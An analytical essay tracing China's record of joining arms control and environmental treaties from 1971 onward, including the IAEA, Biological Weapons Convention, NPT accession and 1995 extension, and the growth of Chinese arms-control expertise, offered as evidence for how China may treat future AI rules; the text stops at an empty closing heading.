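# China's record of joining arms control and environmental agreements, and what it suggests about AI rules

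## China's treaty record since 1971

When the People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, it belonged to almost none of the existing arms control agreements and denounced the most important ones. Today it is a party to most arms control treaties open to all states, and to the main agreements on the ozone layer and the climate. Most of this change happened between 1984, when China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Biological Weapons Convention, and 2016, when it ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change.

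The Chinese government now also asks for international rules on artificial intelligence. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) backed a "universally inclusive" mechanism to govern military uses of AI. There is still too little international law on AI to show how China treats such rules, so its conduct towards older agreements over more than forty years is better evidence.

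### Regimes, treaties and supplier groups

China joined the nuclear non-proliferation regime in stages, so any single date for its entry is misleading. A regime is a set of rules, and usually an organisation, through which states govern one issue. This one rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Groups of exporting states also keep lists of nuclear equipment that they sell only under conditions. China joined the IAEA in 1984, the NPT in 1992 and the exporters' groups in 1997 and 2004.

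States commit themselves to treaties through several legal steps. Under the definitions in the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification has not yet consented to the treaty's obligations. It has shown that it intends to continue the process of joining, and it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state gives its consent by ratifying the treaty, usually after domestic approval. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes only one step. Some states "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead, also with the same effect. China approved the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and accepted the latest ozone amendment, and both bind it as fully as if it had ratified them.

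Adherence is looser than any of these. A state adheres when it promises to follow a group's guidelines without joining it. The promise is political, and the state can drop it without the formal notice that most treaties require. China's promises to the United States about missile exports were of this sort.

Who controls admission to an agreement matters as much as the form of its commitments. A universal treaty is open to every state. The Chemical Weapons Convention is typical. According to OPCW (2018), the organisation that runs it, a state that missed the period for signature may accede at any time. No existing party can prevent that. A supplier group is an informal club of exporting states that agree on which sensitive goods to control, and it admits a new member only if all existing members consent. The Arms Control Association describes one such group, the Australia Group, which deals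 with chemical and biological goods, as an informal export control organisation. Supplier groups have guidelines rather than treaty obligations, and one unwilling member can keep an applicant out for decades.

Some universal treaties set lighter or later obligations for poorer countries, so two states that ratify the same text can take on very different burdens. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, China is an Article 5 party, meaning a developing country with later deadlines and access to a fund that richer states pay for. On climate, UNFCCC's *China* also classes it as a developing country, under the label "non-Annex I party". The Kyoto Protocol placed no restrictions on such countries, even the largest emitters, according to the International Trade Centre's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

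### The view from outside

Until 1971 the Republic of China government in Taipei held China's seat at the UN, and the government in Beijing had no part in drafting the main nuclear treaties. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans all nuclear tests except those underground. China exploded its first bomb, above ground, in October 1964. The treaty would have barred Beijing from the only kind of testing it was ready to do, while the three countries that wrote it had already tested for years and could continue underground.

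The NPT drew the same kind of line. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and calls for all other states to go without nuclear weapons. In the 1970s China regarded the treaty as a conspiracy by the two superpowers to keep other countries from getting the bomb, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Beijing also objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to refrain from using or threatening to use their weapons against states without them.

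Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, report a further complaint, that Washington and Moscow meant the NPT to stop China and others from fully developing an arsenal. The text gives little support to this complaint in China's case, because it made China one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states and set no ceiling on their arsenals. Beijing was right that the treaty discriminated, but it made that charge on behalf of states treated worse than China, which the treaty favoured. Meier and Staack trace China's wider attitude to arms control partly to its experience of foreign aggression, above all Japan's use of biological and chemical weapons on Chinese soil between the early 1930s and 1945.

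The UN seat did not settle at once who could sign for China. The government in Taipei signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and ratified it in February 1973, well after it had left the UN. When Beijing acceded in 1984 it declared both acts "illegal and null and void". Its statement is on file in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, the status list that the United States keeps as one of the treaty's depositaries. (A depositary is the government or organisation that holds a treaty's official papers and records who has joined.)

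China was slow to sign treaties after taking its UN seat. In 1973 it signed a protocol to the treaty that keeps Latin America free of nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Relevant International Organizations and Conferences* (2008), it took its place in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which states negotiate arms control treaties, only in 1980. By then Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms had begun. China joined a convention on inhumane conventional weapons in 1982 and the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties in 1983. It joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, has sat on the agency's governing board ever since.

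### The record

Lists of China's treaties differ slightly, usually because some give the date of consent and others the date of entry into force. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists China as joining the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material in February 1989. The IAEA, as depositary, records the accession on 10 January and entry into force on 9 February. Meier and Staack date the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions to 1999 and 2010, when they took effect, although they opened for signature in 1997 and 2008.

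The table uses the date China consented to each agreement, except for the test ban, which China has only signed, and the IAEA agreements, which are listed by the year they entered into force. The second column gives the year a treaty opened for signature, or the year states adopted an amendment or founded a group. Dates for the ozone agreements come from the Ozone Secretariat, for the Chemical Weapons Convention from the OPCW, and for Kyoto from the UN Treaty Collection. For the NPT, the Chinese ministry gives March 1992, as does a secondary record, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

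| Agreement | Opened | China joined | Form of commitment | Did it limit something China had or was doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms control** | | | | |
| IAEA | 1957 | 1984 | Membership | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1984 | Accession | No, by China's own statement |
| IAEA safeguards agreement; Additional Protocol | Bilateral | 1989; 2002 | Agreements with the agency | Hardly: China chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection |
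| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1992 | Accession | Its arsenal, no; nuclear help to other states, yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | Signature 1993, ratification 1997 | Yes: a chemical weapons programme |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1996 | Signature only | Yes: nuclear tests |
| **Environment** | | | | |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | 1985 | 1989 | Accession | No: research and cooperation |
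| Montreal Protocol; London Amendment | 1987; 1990 | 1991 | Accession | Yes, with later deadlines: CFCs and similar chemicals |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 1992 | 2003 | Accession | Yes: HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs |
| Montreal and Beijing Amendments | 1997; 1999 | 2010 | Acceptance | Yes: trade licences, HCFC production |
| Kigali Amendment | 2016 | 2021 | Acceptance | Yes: HFCs, a later substitute |
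| UN climate convention | 1992 | 1993 | Signature 1992, ratification 1993 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1998 | 2002 | Signature 1998, approval 2002 | No |
| Paris Agreement | 2016 | 2016 | Signature and ratification | Only through targets that China sets itself |
| **Export pledges and supplier groups** | | | | |
| Missile pledges to the United States | n/a | 1992, 1994, 2000 | Political promises | Yes: missile exports |
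| Zangger Committee (nuclear goods) | 1971 | 1997 | Membership | Yes: nuclear exports |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 2004 | Membership | Yes: nuclear exports |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Outside | Application in 2004 | n/a |
| Australia Group; Wassenaar Arrangement | 1985; 1996 | Outside | Contacts only | n/a |
| **Refusals** | | | | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Never | None | It would have: tests above ground, until 1980 |
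| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Never | Observer at meetings | It would have: landmines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Never | Observer at meetings | It would have: cluster munitions |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | Never | None | It would have: the nuclear arsenal |

The entries cluster in the 1990s. Between February 1991 and October 1997, China joined at least ten arms control and environmental treaties, protocols and amendments. Those not in the table include a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the protocols to the African nuclear-weapon-free zone. According to the dates in WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories* and AMP EID's *China*, it ratified both the UN climate convention and the Convention on Biological Diversity on 5 January 1993. Meier and Staack similarly describe China as a latecomer that stepped up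 its involvement in the mid-1980s and had largely caught up with the mainstream ten years later.

The bunching exaggerates the change a little, since six of those ten agreements did not exist before 1992. The end of the Cold War led to many new treaties, and every active government signed a lot of them. The delay between a treaty's opening for signature and China's first formal step is a better measure. China acceded to the Outer Space Treaty almost 17 years after it opened, to the Biological Weapons Convention after twelve and a half, to the seabed treaty after 20 and to the NPT after nearly 24. But it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the test ban and the Paris Agreement on the day each opened. By then it was also taking part in negotiating such treaties. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban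 Treaty* notes China's part in the test ban negotiations, which ran in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996.

However, China has sometimes signed a treaty quickly and then ratified it years later or not at all. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after signing it, and four days before it entered into force. It signed the nuclear test ban on 24 September 1996, but the UN Treaty Collection's *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires* still showed no Chinese ratification in November 2025. The State Council Information Office nonetheless includes the test ban in an annex listing 26 agreements that China "has joined". Long delays also recurred after China joined the ozone regime. It took more than ten years to join the Copenhagen Amendment, nearly 13 to accept the Montreal Amendment and more than ten to accept the Beijing Amendment.

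No weapons treaty that China joined before 1993 required it to give up a weapon it admitted to having. The last column of the table involves some judgement, however, and the entry for biological weapons rests on China's word that it never produced or possessed any. The Chemical Weapons Convention did require China to give up weapons, and Meier and Staack report that it declared and dismantled its programme under the convention's rules. The test ban restricted a nuclear force that was still under development. These two cases show that China has accepted treaties that constrained its weapons programmes. But it has also refused four treaties that are open to any state, each of which would have required it to give up a weapon or a kind of test that it wanted to keep. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) leaves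 China's status blank for the oldest of the four.

China's record with the supplier groups is different. It belongs to both nuclear groups but to none of the three that deal with missiles, chemical and biological goods, or conventional arms and dual-use technology. The State Council Information Office endorses the view of many developing countries that non-proliferation works best through universal and non-discriminatory agreements, and says that China therefore "maintains contacts" with the other three. This explanation leaves out that China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and the members did not agree to admit it. Unlike absence from a universal treaty, which is China's own decision, absence from a supplier group may therefore be the decision of other countries.

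## The first treaties: the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT

China joined the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT without giving up a nuclear warhead or cancelling a test. Their light requirements help to explain why China accepted them before more demanding agreements, but cannot explain when it joined. China could have joined any of the three soon after it took its UN seat in 1971, but it waited about 12 years to join the first two and 20 to join the NPT.

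### Reactors and the IAEA

At the end of the 1970s China's nuclear industry worked almost entirely for the military. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials, reports that the industry had between 100,000 and 150,000 employees and was a heavy burden on the state budget. Deng Xiaoping wanted to quadruple the country's economic output in twenty years, but power shortages were already leaving factories idle. The government therefore planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, roughly the output of ten large reactors. It also told the nuclear industry to shift from 80% military work to 80% civilian work.

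China could neither design nor build such plants alone. French, West German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers wanted to sell to it. But most reactor designs outside the Soviet Union derived from American ones, and only American companies had given foreign buyers complete reactor plans. US law barred those companies from selling reactors to China until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement. Talks began in autumn 1981, but Washington suspended them in 1982 because China was exporting nuclear materials without safeguards and refused to change its practice.

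Beijing then gave way within about eighteen months. It announced in the summer of 1983 that it would apply to join the IAEA, whose members voted in October to admit it, and it joined on 1 January 1984. At the same time it promised that its nuclear exports would serve only peaceful purposes, that buyers would not pass them on without Chinese consent, and that all of them would be under IAEA safeguards, a condition it had rejected in 1982. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation and did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. Chinese officials privately told the Americans that the government had dropped Mao's view that the spread of nuclear weapons to socialist countries was good for peace.

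The two governments initialled the agreement during President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984. They delayed signing it until July 1985 while American officials sought firmer assurances about China's nuclear help to Pakistan. Congress approved the agreement that December but required the president to certify China's conduct on proliferation before any nuclear trade could begin. Reagan would not certify it, and the agreement went unused for more than ten years.

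Medeiros argues that the prospect of American reactors led China to make its first non-proliferation commitments. The sequence of events supports this: China refused to make a promise in 1982, lost the talks, and then made the promise in 1983. But American reactors were probably not the only attraction. China stayed in the IAEA and repeated its export pledges after Congress had effectively blocked the agreement. It had other suppliers to deal with, and by 1985 it was writing IAEA safeguards into its own nuclear agreements with Brazil and Argentina. Safeguards had become a normal condition of nuclear trade with any partner.

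Membership was also useful in itself. China's seat on the governing board gave it a say in approving safeguards agreements and in referring violators to the UN Security Council. Chinese nuclear officials attended the agency's annual conference in Vienna and learned how other exporters did business. Sha Zukang, later China's ambassador for disarmament, says in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that China at first suspected the IAEA of being a watchdog for rich countries. By 1995, he says, China viewed the agency favourably because it had helped the new civilian nuclear industry meet technical standards.

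Joining the IAEA did not oblige China to admit inspectors, and because China was open about having nuclear weapons, they had no hidden bomb programme to find. China nevertheless offered in 1985 to put some of its civilian plants under safeguards, and the resulting agreement entered into force in 1989. China chooses which plants to offer and excludes military sites. Medeiros thinks Beijing meant the offer to narrow the gap between states with and without nuclear weapons, and he says China gave up nothing by making it. States without nuclear weapons had long complained that only their power industries had to accept inspectors. China's offer answered that complaint without exposing anything important to its weapons programme.

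### A ban without inspectors

China acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention on 15 November 1984, ten months after joining the IAEA. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. However, it has no verification mechanism and no institution capable of monitoring compliance, according to Caballero-Anthony (2026) in *Global trends in biotechnology and other emerging biological risks*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office. Governments are supposed to exchange reports on subjects such as their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but have no legal duty to do so.

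A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. China and the other four permanent members can each veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Council has never carried one out.

China criticised these gaps on the day it joined. Its statement, preserved in the British FCO file *Hong Kong localisation of laws regarding biological weapons* (1992), recalled that China had been a victim of biological weapons and declared that it had never produced or possessed any and never would. It then listed the convention's "defects": the text did not explicitly prohibit the use of biological weapons, contained no concrete measures for supervision and verification, and provided no forceful sanctions against violators. The first complaint mattered little in practice,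 because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned use. The other two were sound, and they also show how little China risked by joining, since it had nothing to destroy unless its declaration was false, and in that case nobody had the power to find out.

The US government believes it was false. In 2005, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview*, Washington concluded that China had run an offensive programme before 1984 and still kept parts of it, in violation of the convention. It named a military medical institute in Beijing and a vaccine producer in Lanzhou as possibly connected with the work. By 2010 the State Department no longer accused China of having a current programme. Instead it complained that China's voluntary reports had not documented the old programme or its elimination (quoted in Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021).

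The American account of China's past programme has since become more specific. In 2022 the State Department said that offensive work had continued until 1987, as The Washington Times (2022) reported. That is a more serious accusation than leaving an old programme out of a voluntary declaration, which breaks no rule of the convention. Running an offensive programme for some three years after accession would have violated the convention's central rule. Later American reports have dealt mainly with research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The 2024 report raised Chinese military work on marine toxins, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The next report repeated the concerns about disclosure and added that the Chinese military was using AI in such research, according to The Washington Times (2025).

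China rejects all of this. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has always met its obligations and has filed a report every year since 1989. The ministry also argues that a verification mechanism would be the best way to ensure compliance, and says China submitted a working paper making this case during talks between 2023 and 2025. China took the same position in its 2000 defence white paper. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification and the negotiations collapsed, so China has been able to call for inspections for a quarter of a century without having to admit any inspectors.

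China has been less forthcoming in direct talks. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials failed to appear at a video meeting with American counterparts on the subject, citing technical problems. It was their first refusal in four years, and they refused again the next year. These refusals weaken China's claim to openness but do not prove that it has biological weapons. The American case also has weaknesses, because the State Department publishes little of the intelligence behind its conclusions and has changed its central charge from a current violation to a past one. At most, the public record supports the claim that China may have had a biological weapons programme when it joined the convention. If it did, the convention formally required China to sacrifice that programme, and China either did so late and in secret or did not do so at all.

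### Objections to the NPT

China's charge that the NPT was discriminatory was milder than the position it took before it had a bomb. In 1963 the government argued that nuclear weapons endangered peace in the hands of imperialist countries but protected it in the hands of socialist ones. When states began signing the NPT in 1968, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion" between Washington and Moscow.

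China acted more cautiously than this language suggested. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test, that it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make atomic bombs. Medeiros cites reports that China turned down requests from Egypt in the late 1960s and from Libya in 1970. China also feared a nuclear-armed Japan. It had no general policy of spreading the bomb, though Pakistan was the major exception.

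Chinese officials based their objection on the claim that countries sought nuclear weapons because the superpowers threatened them with theirs, as the United States had threatened China in the 1950s. They argued that the weapons would therefore keep spreading to new countries until the two largest arsenals shrank, and that Washington and Moscow were responsible for stopping the spread. This argument excused China from doing anything itself, but it also gave China a way to drop its opposition if those arsenals shrank, which they began to do in the second half of the 1980s.

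By 1984 China had accepted most of the NPT's substance. Zhao Ziyang told the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that the treaty was discriminatory but that China neither favoured nor encouraged proliferation and took no part in it. American negotiators pressed Beijing to sign the treaty, but China refused. Medeiros explains the refusal partly by China's identification with the developing world and partly by domestic politics. Deng was still consolidating his power and pushing through disputed economic reforms, and signing a treaty that Mao's government had denounced would have given conservatives grounds to attack him.

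### Accession after Tiananmen

China's internal debate on joining the NPT began in late 1987 or early 1988. Officials who worked on arms control had noticed that China was opposing on principle a treaty whose obligations it had already largely taken on. The case for joining was strengthened by progress between the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and were negotiating cuts in long-range ones. This progress was especially important in winning the Chinese military's support. Developing countries had also kept joining the treaty, including Vietnam in 1982, North Korea in 1985 and Saudi Arabia in 1988, which made it hard to argue that the treaty was a superpower plot against them. Some Chinese writers added that it would help keep Japan and Taiwan from getting nuclear weapons.

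In August 1990 China sent observers to the conference that reviews the NPT every five years. Zou Yunhua, a colonel and one of the army's leading arms control experts, wrote that year that the treaty had defects but was still the pillar of efforts against proliferation.

By then China had another reason to join agreements. In June 1989 the army had killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square, and Western governments and Japan had responded by cutting off high-level contacts and aid. Beijing wanted to be seen again as a respectable power. In June 1991 France announced, without telling China beforehand, that it would join the NPT. This would leave China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. That month Chinese officials told Reginald Bartholomew, a senior American diplomat, that they were "seriously considering" signing.

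Premier Li Peng announced on 10 August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to sign the NPT. A spokesman added that China would attach no conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrialised democracy to visit Beijing since the 1989 Tiananmen killings. He wanted China to do more against proliferation. Japan had provided about 70% of China's development aid before suspending much of it in 1989. During the visit Kaifu announced $1.5 million for flood relief, and the two sides discussed some $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects. China acceded to the treaty in March 1992, five months before France.

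China gave up little by joining the NPT because the treaty requires much less of nuclear-weapon states than of others. Nuclear-weapon states must not hand over nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear states to acquire them, and they may supply those states with nuclear materials only under safeguards. They also promise to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. The treaty did not limit China's arsenal or tests, so China had to restrict only its nuclear exports, and it had already made similar promises about those in 1984. Even this restriction was loose because, as Medeiros notes, the NPT does not specify what export controls a state must adopt, and it contains no means of enforcement.

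The NPT required little of China's arsenal, which explains why the military did not strongly resist joining once Beijing wanted to. But the treaty had required just as little in 1968, so the reason for wanting to join must lie elsewhere. Money from abroad is one possible reason. China's nuclear industry backed accession because it hoped to revive the 1985 agreement with the United States, and announcing the decision during Kaifu's visit pleased Japan, China's largest donor. Neither consideration seems decisive, because the American agreement stayed dormant for years after 1992 and Japan had its own reasons for restoring relations.

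Status and isolation explain more. After France's announcement, China risked being alone among the nuclear powers in staying outside the treaty, when it was already diplomatically isolated. Medeiros concludes that the French decision affected only the timing, since Beijing had been debating accession for about three years and it was by then inevitable. The debate did begin before Tiananmen, so isolation cannot have started it, but "inevitable" is too strong. His evidence comes largely from interviews with Chinese officials about ten years later, and officials are more likely to remember such a step as the result of their own reflection than as a concession to pressure. He also reports that the wish to escape isolation mattered particularly to the senior leaders, who had the final say. Most likely, specialists had made accession respectable inside the government by 1990, and the leadership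 took it up in 1991 because it needed a gesture that the outside world would welcome.

Joining the NPT quickly raised China's standing. In September 1992 the US arms control agency gave a dinner in honour of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. An internal American memo, *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States* (Burk, 1992), records that the United States, Britain and Russia used the evening to brief China and France on preparations for the 1995 conference that would decide how long the NPT would last.

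### The 1995 extension

The NPT entered into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. After that, its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted it to be permanent. Egypt, Mexico and others in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mainly developing countries, preferred to limit the extension to 25 years, which would let them threaten to end the treaty if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

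China belonged to the first group because of its weapons, but its diplomacy also placed it in the second. Sha Zukang, the working head of its delegation, had spent almost three years promoting indefinite extension alongside American diplomats. In the Wilson Center interview, he says he arrived in New York to find that his government had decided to support a 25-year extension instead. Opponents of indefinite extension had won the debate at home while he was serving abroad. They argued that a permanent treaty would let the five powers keep their weapons for ever, and that rich countries had broken their promise to help others with civilian nuclear energy.

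Sha says he reversed the decision with three arguments. His main one was that many sponsors of the resolution for indefinite extension were small, poor countries on excellent terms with Beijing, and China made it a rule not to work against the wishes of developing countries. He also noticed that the Non-Aligned Movement's own statement did not insist on 25 years. His second argument was that a fixed term would give states 25 years to prepare for a date after which they could legally own nuclear weapons. His third was that China could not stop the resolution, because nearly 100 of the treaty's 178 parties, a majority, already sponsored it.

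The story depends on Sha's own account. He told it 21 years later, said he had never revealed it before, and is its hero. He also misremembers dates. He puts China's accession to the NPT in 1993, whereas China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) gives 1992, and he dates China's entry into the IAEA to 1980, four years too early. The outline is still believable, because Sha had little to gain from admitting that his government had nearly broken with the other four nuclear powers. A late reversal of this kind would also leave little public evidence.

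If he is right, China's interest as a nuclear power was not enough to decide its position. A permanent NPT would protect China's privileged status and keep its neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons, yet the government at first chose the other option. His first argument succeeded because it removed a conflict between two of Beijing's concerns. Once a majority of developing countries supported indefinite extension, China could vote with the nuclear powers without appearing to desert the poorer countries. The episode does not show which side China would have taken if that majority had opposed indefinite extension.

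China's willingness to speak for developing countries had limits. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, told his old friend Sha that China should set an example by disarming first. Sha replied that the superpowers had to disarm first and that China, Britain and France would follow.

Sha then made the case for extension to Ali Alatas, the foreign minister of Indonesia, which chaired the Non-Aligned Movement. He told Alatas that the treaty was already practically permanent, so the movement should ask for something in return. In May 1995 the conference extended the NPT indefinitely and also adopted a set of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. The first goal was a complete ban on nuclear tests, which China was still carrying out.

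## How China built the expertise to negotiate

When talks on that test ban began in 1994, China's delegation could call on diplomats, military officers and weapons scientists who had studied the subject for years. Fifteen years earlier, China had almost no such people.

Negotiating a test ban takes specialists who can define which explosions count as tests, choose instruments that could detect a hidden one, and decide what inspectors may look at. A government without them can still vote on the text, but it cannot tell whether a harmless-looking clause would cripple one of its own weapons programmes or leave a rival room to cheat. Joining a finished treaty takes much less knowledge, because the government only has to accept or refuse the text. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT in this way.

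### Five diplomats and a seat in Geneva

In 1978 China's leaders decided to take part in a UN special session on disarmament, which created the Conference on Disarmament. China liked the new body because its 40 members took turns chairing it, while the United States and the Soviet Union had dominated its predecessor. Once China took its seat in 1980, it needed a position on everything the conference discussed, including a possible ban on chemical weapons.

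In a thesis chapter on China's arms control specialists, Medeiros reports that the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division in 1982 with five officials, who knew about international organisations in general but not about weapons. In 1983 the ministry appointed Qian Jiadong, a former secretary to Premier Zhou Enlai, to the new post of disarmament ambassador. The leadership trusted Qian, but he had no experience of arms control. Sha Zukang, the working head of China's delegation at the 1995 NPT conference, had learned arms control in the disarmament division.

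The diplomats sent working papers home from Geneva and needed someone in Beijing to explain the technical parts. They turned to the information centre of the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, which oversaw China's arms manufacturers. The centre formed a working group of three to five people in 1983 and began sending its staff to Geneva in rotation. The army's General Staff had been sending intelligence officers there since about 1982, at first mainly to learn. One retired diplomat told Medeiros that he had not met the soldiers and defence-industry officials who worked on arms control until his first trip to the conference.

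American policy gave these scattered officials a reason to meet at home. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missiles, and Chinese experts worried about how it would affect the nuclear competition between the superpowers. In October 1986 more than 50 of them met in the resort town of Beidaihe for China's first large conference on arms control, though nobody from the nuclear weapons or missile institutes presented a paper.

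### The weapons laboratories and their foreign contacts

China's nuclear weapons scientists took up arms control research only in the late 1980s. Two institutions did most of it. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Sichuan province, runs most of the country's nuclear weapons research, production and testing. It made detailed technical studies and built equipment for verifying treaties. Its Beijing branch, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, designs weapons. It worked on arms control questions that involved both physics and policy, such as how much a test ban should cover. In 1990 the two institutions started master's and doctoral programmes in the physics of arms control.

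Foreigners helped to draw these scientists in. In 1988 the Beijing institute and a Chinese think tank held an arms control conference with a disarmament school based in Italy. A grant from the American MacArthur Foundation paid part of the cost. The conference had 58 Chinese and 8 foreign participants, and by 2000 the series was attracting 97 Chinese and 50 foreign participants. Also in 1988, the US National Academy of Sciences began meeting regularly with Chinese weapons scientists. Eight Chinese experts came to the first meeting and 28 to the third, in 1992. The sessions that the Chinese side held to prepare for these meetings grew into a standing group of experts, which met every month or two to discuss subjects such as nuclear testing and missile defence.

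American universities trained some of China's arms control specialists. Stanford had received more than 20 Chinese visitors by 2000, and several of the first went home to found research programmes. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, credits the Stanford programme with laying the foundation for a Chinese community of specialists. At Princeton, the physicist Frank von Hippel invited young scientists including Shen Dingli and Li Bin, who became two of China's best-known arms control scholars. A more official exchange, a series of joint workshops between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, began in 1995 but stopped in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

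Medeiros's thesis still gives American contact only a supporting role. He finds that the greatest influence "by far" was China's growing part in the Geneva conference and the UN, which created a constant need for people who understood the agenda. He also concedes that the evidence for American influence on what Chinese experts chose to study is mostly anecdotal or based on timing. He is cautious even though he had some reason to rate such programmes highly, having worked at a centre in Monterey, California, that trained Chinese diplomats.

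Chinese experts also learned arguments against US policy from their American contacts. Scientists from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of missile defence, explained to Chinese colleagues how advanced regional defences could undermine the treaty that limited national ones. Chinese nuclear and missile scientists then pressed their Foreign Ministry to challenge the United States on the issue.

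### The white paper of 1995

In November 1995 the Chinese government published its first white paper on arms control, the 34-page *China: Arms Control and Disarmament*. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, judge that most of its contents were already public and its importance was mainly symbolic. They attribute it largely to pressure from China's neighbours. That August the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security, had asked its members for voluntary annual statements of defence policy. The Pentagon was also urging China to be more open, and the white paper appeared as Joseph Nye, a senior American defence official, arrived in China.

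Foreign governments welcomed the document more warmly than Chinese officials had expected. Chinese diplomats then began calling for a fuller one, and China published a white paper on national defence in July 1998, in time for that year's meeting of the forum. Six or seven people from the General Staff, the Academy of Military Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the State Council's information office drafted it, with the officers in charge. A request from abroad had created work for specialists, and the warm reception gave them an argument for doing more. The white paper still contained few facts, because the army continued to regard secrecy about its strengths and weaknesses as a form of deterrence.

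### The department of 1997 and its rivals

By the mid-1990s the Foreign Ministry's five disarmament officials had become 15, and they could not keep up. In autumn 1997 the ministry turned their division into a full Department of Arms Control and Disarmament with about 40 staff, although it was shrinking elsewhere. Medeiros gives three reasons: the workload, the need for people to specialise, and the greater weight that a department's director-general carries in arguments with other ministries. Sha Zukang became its first head. Gill and Medeiros describe four divisions:

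| Division | Subjects |
|---|---|
| First | Nuclear testing, non-proliferation, material for bombs, nuclear export controls |
| Second | Chemical and biological weapons, including compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and chemical export controls |
| Third | Missiles and conventional weapons, including missile exports, landmines and the UN's register of arms sales |
| Fourth | Research for the department, and some work on South-East Asian security |

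The department led on treaties but had less say over exports and very little over military openness. The army had its own experts and, since 1991, its own coordinating body, the "703 Small Group". In a 2021 speech, Sha credited an "Office-703", apparently the same body or its successor, with training many of China's specialists. The speech appears in Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*.

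The defence-industry commission coordinated arms control research across the weapons makers until the government reorganised it in 1998. Its arms control office and information centre then moved to a new military body, the General Armaments Department, which also took over most of the responsibility for the two nuclear weapons institutes. This gave the army direct control of much of the technical knowledge that the diplomats relied on. The commission, now led by civilians, still helped check applications to export sensitive goods. The reorganisation also meant that officials who vetted nuclear and aerospace exports no longer belonged to the corporations that profited from them, which Gill and Medeiros welcome.

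Expertise in one office did not always reach another. Gill and Medeiros cite a former Chinese diplomat's account of one case from the late 1980s. The Foreign Ministry's American department had a draft of new international guidelines on missile exports, but it did not know that another part of the ministry was helping to negotiate a missile sale to Saudi Arabia that contradicted those guidelines.

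### Did expertise come first?

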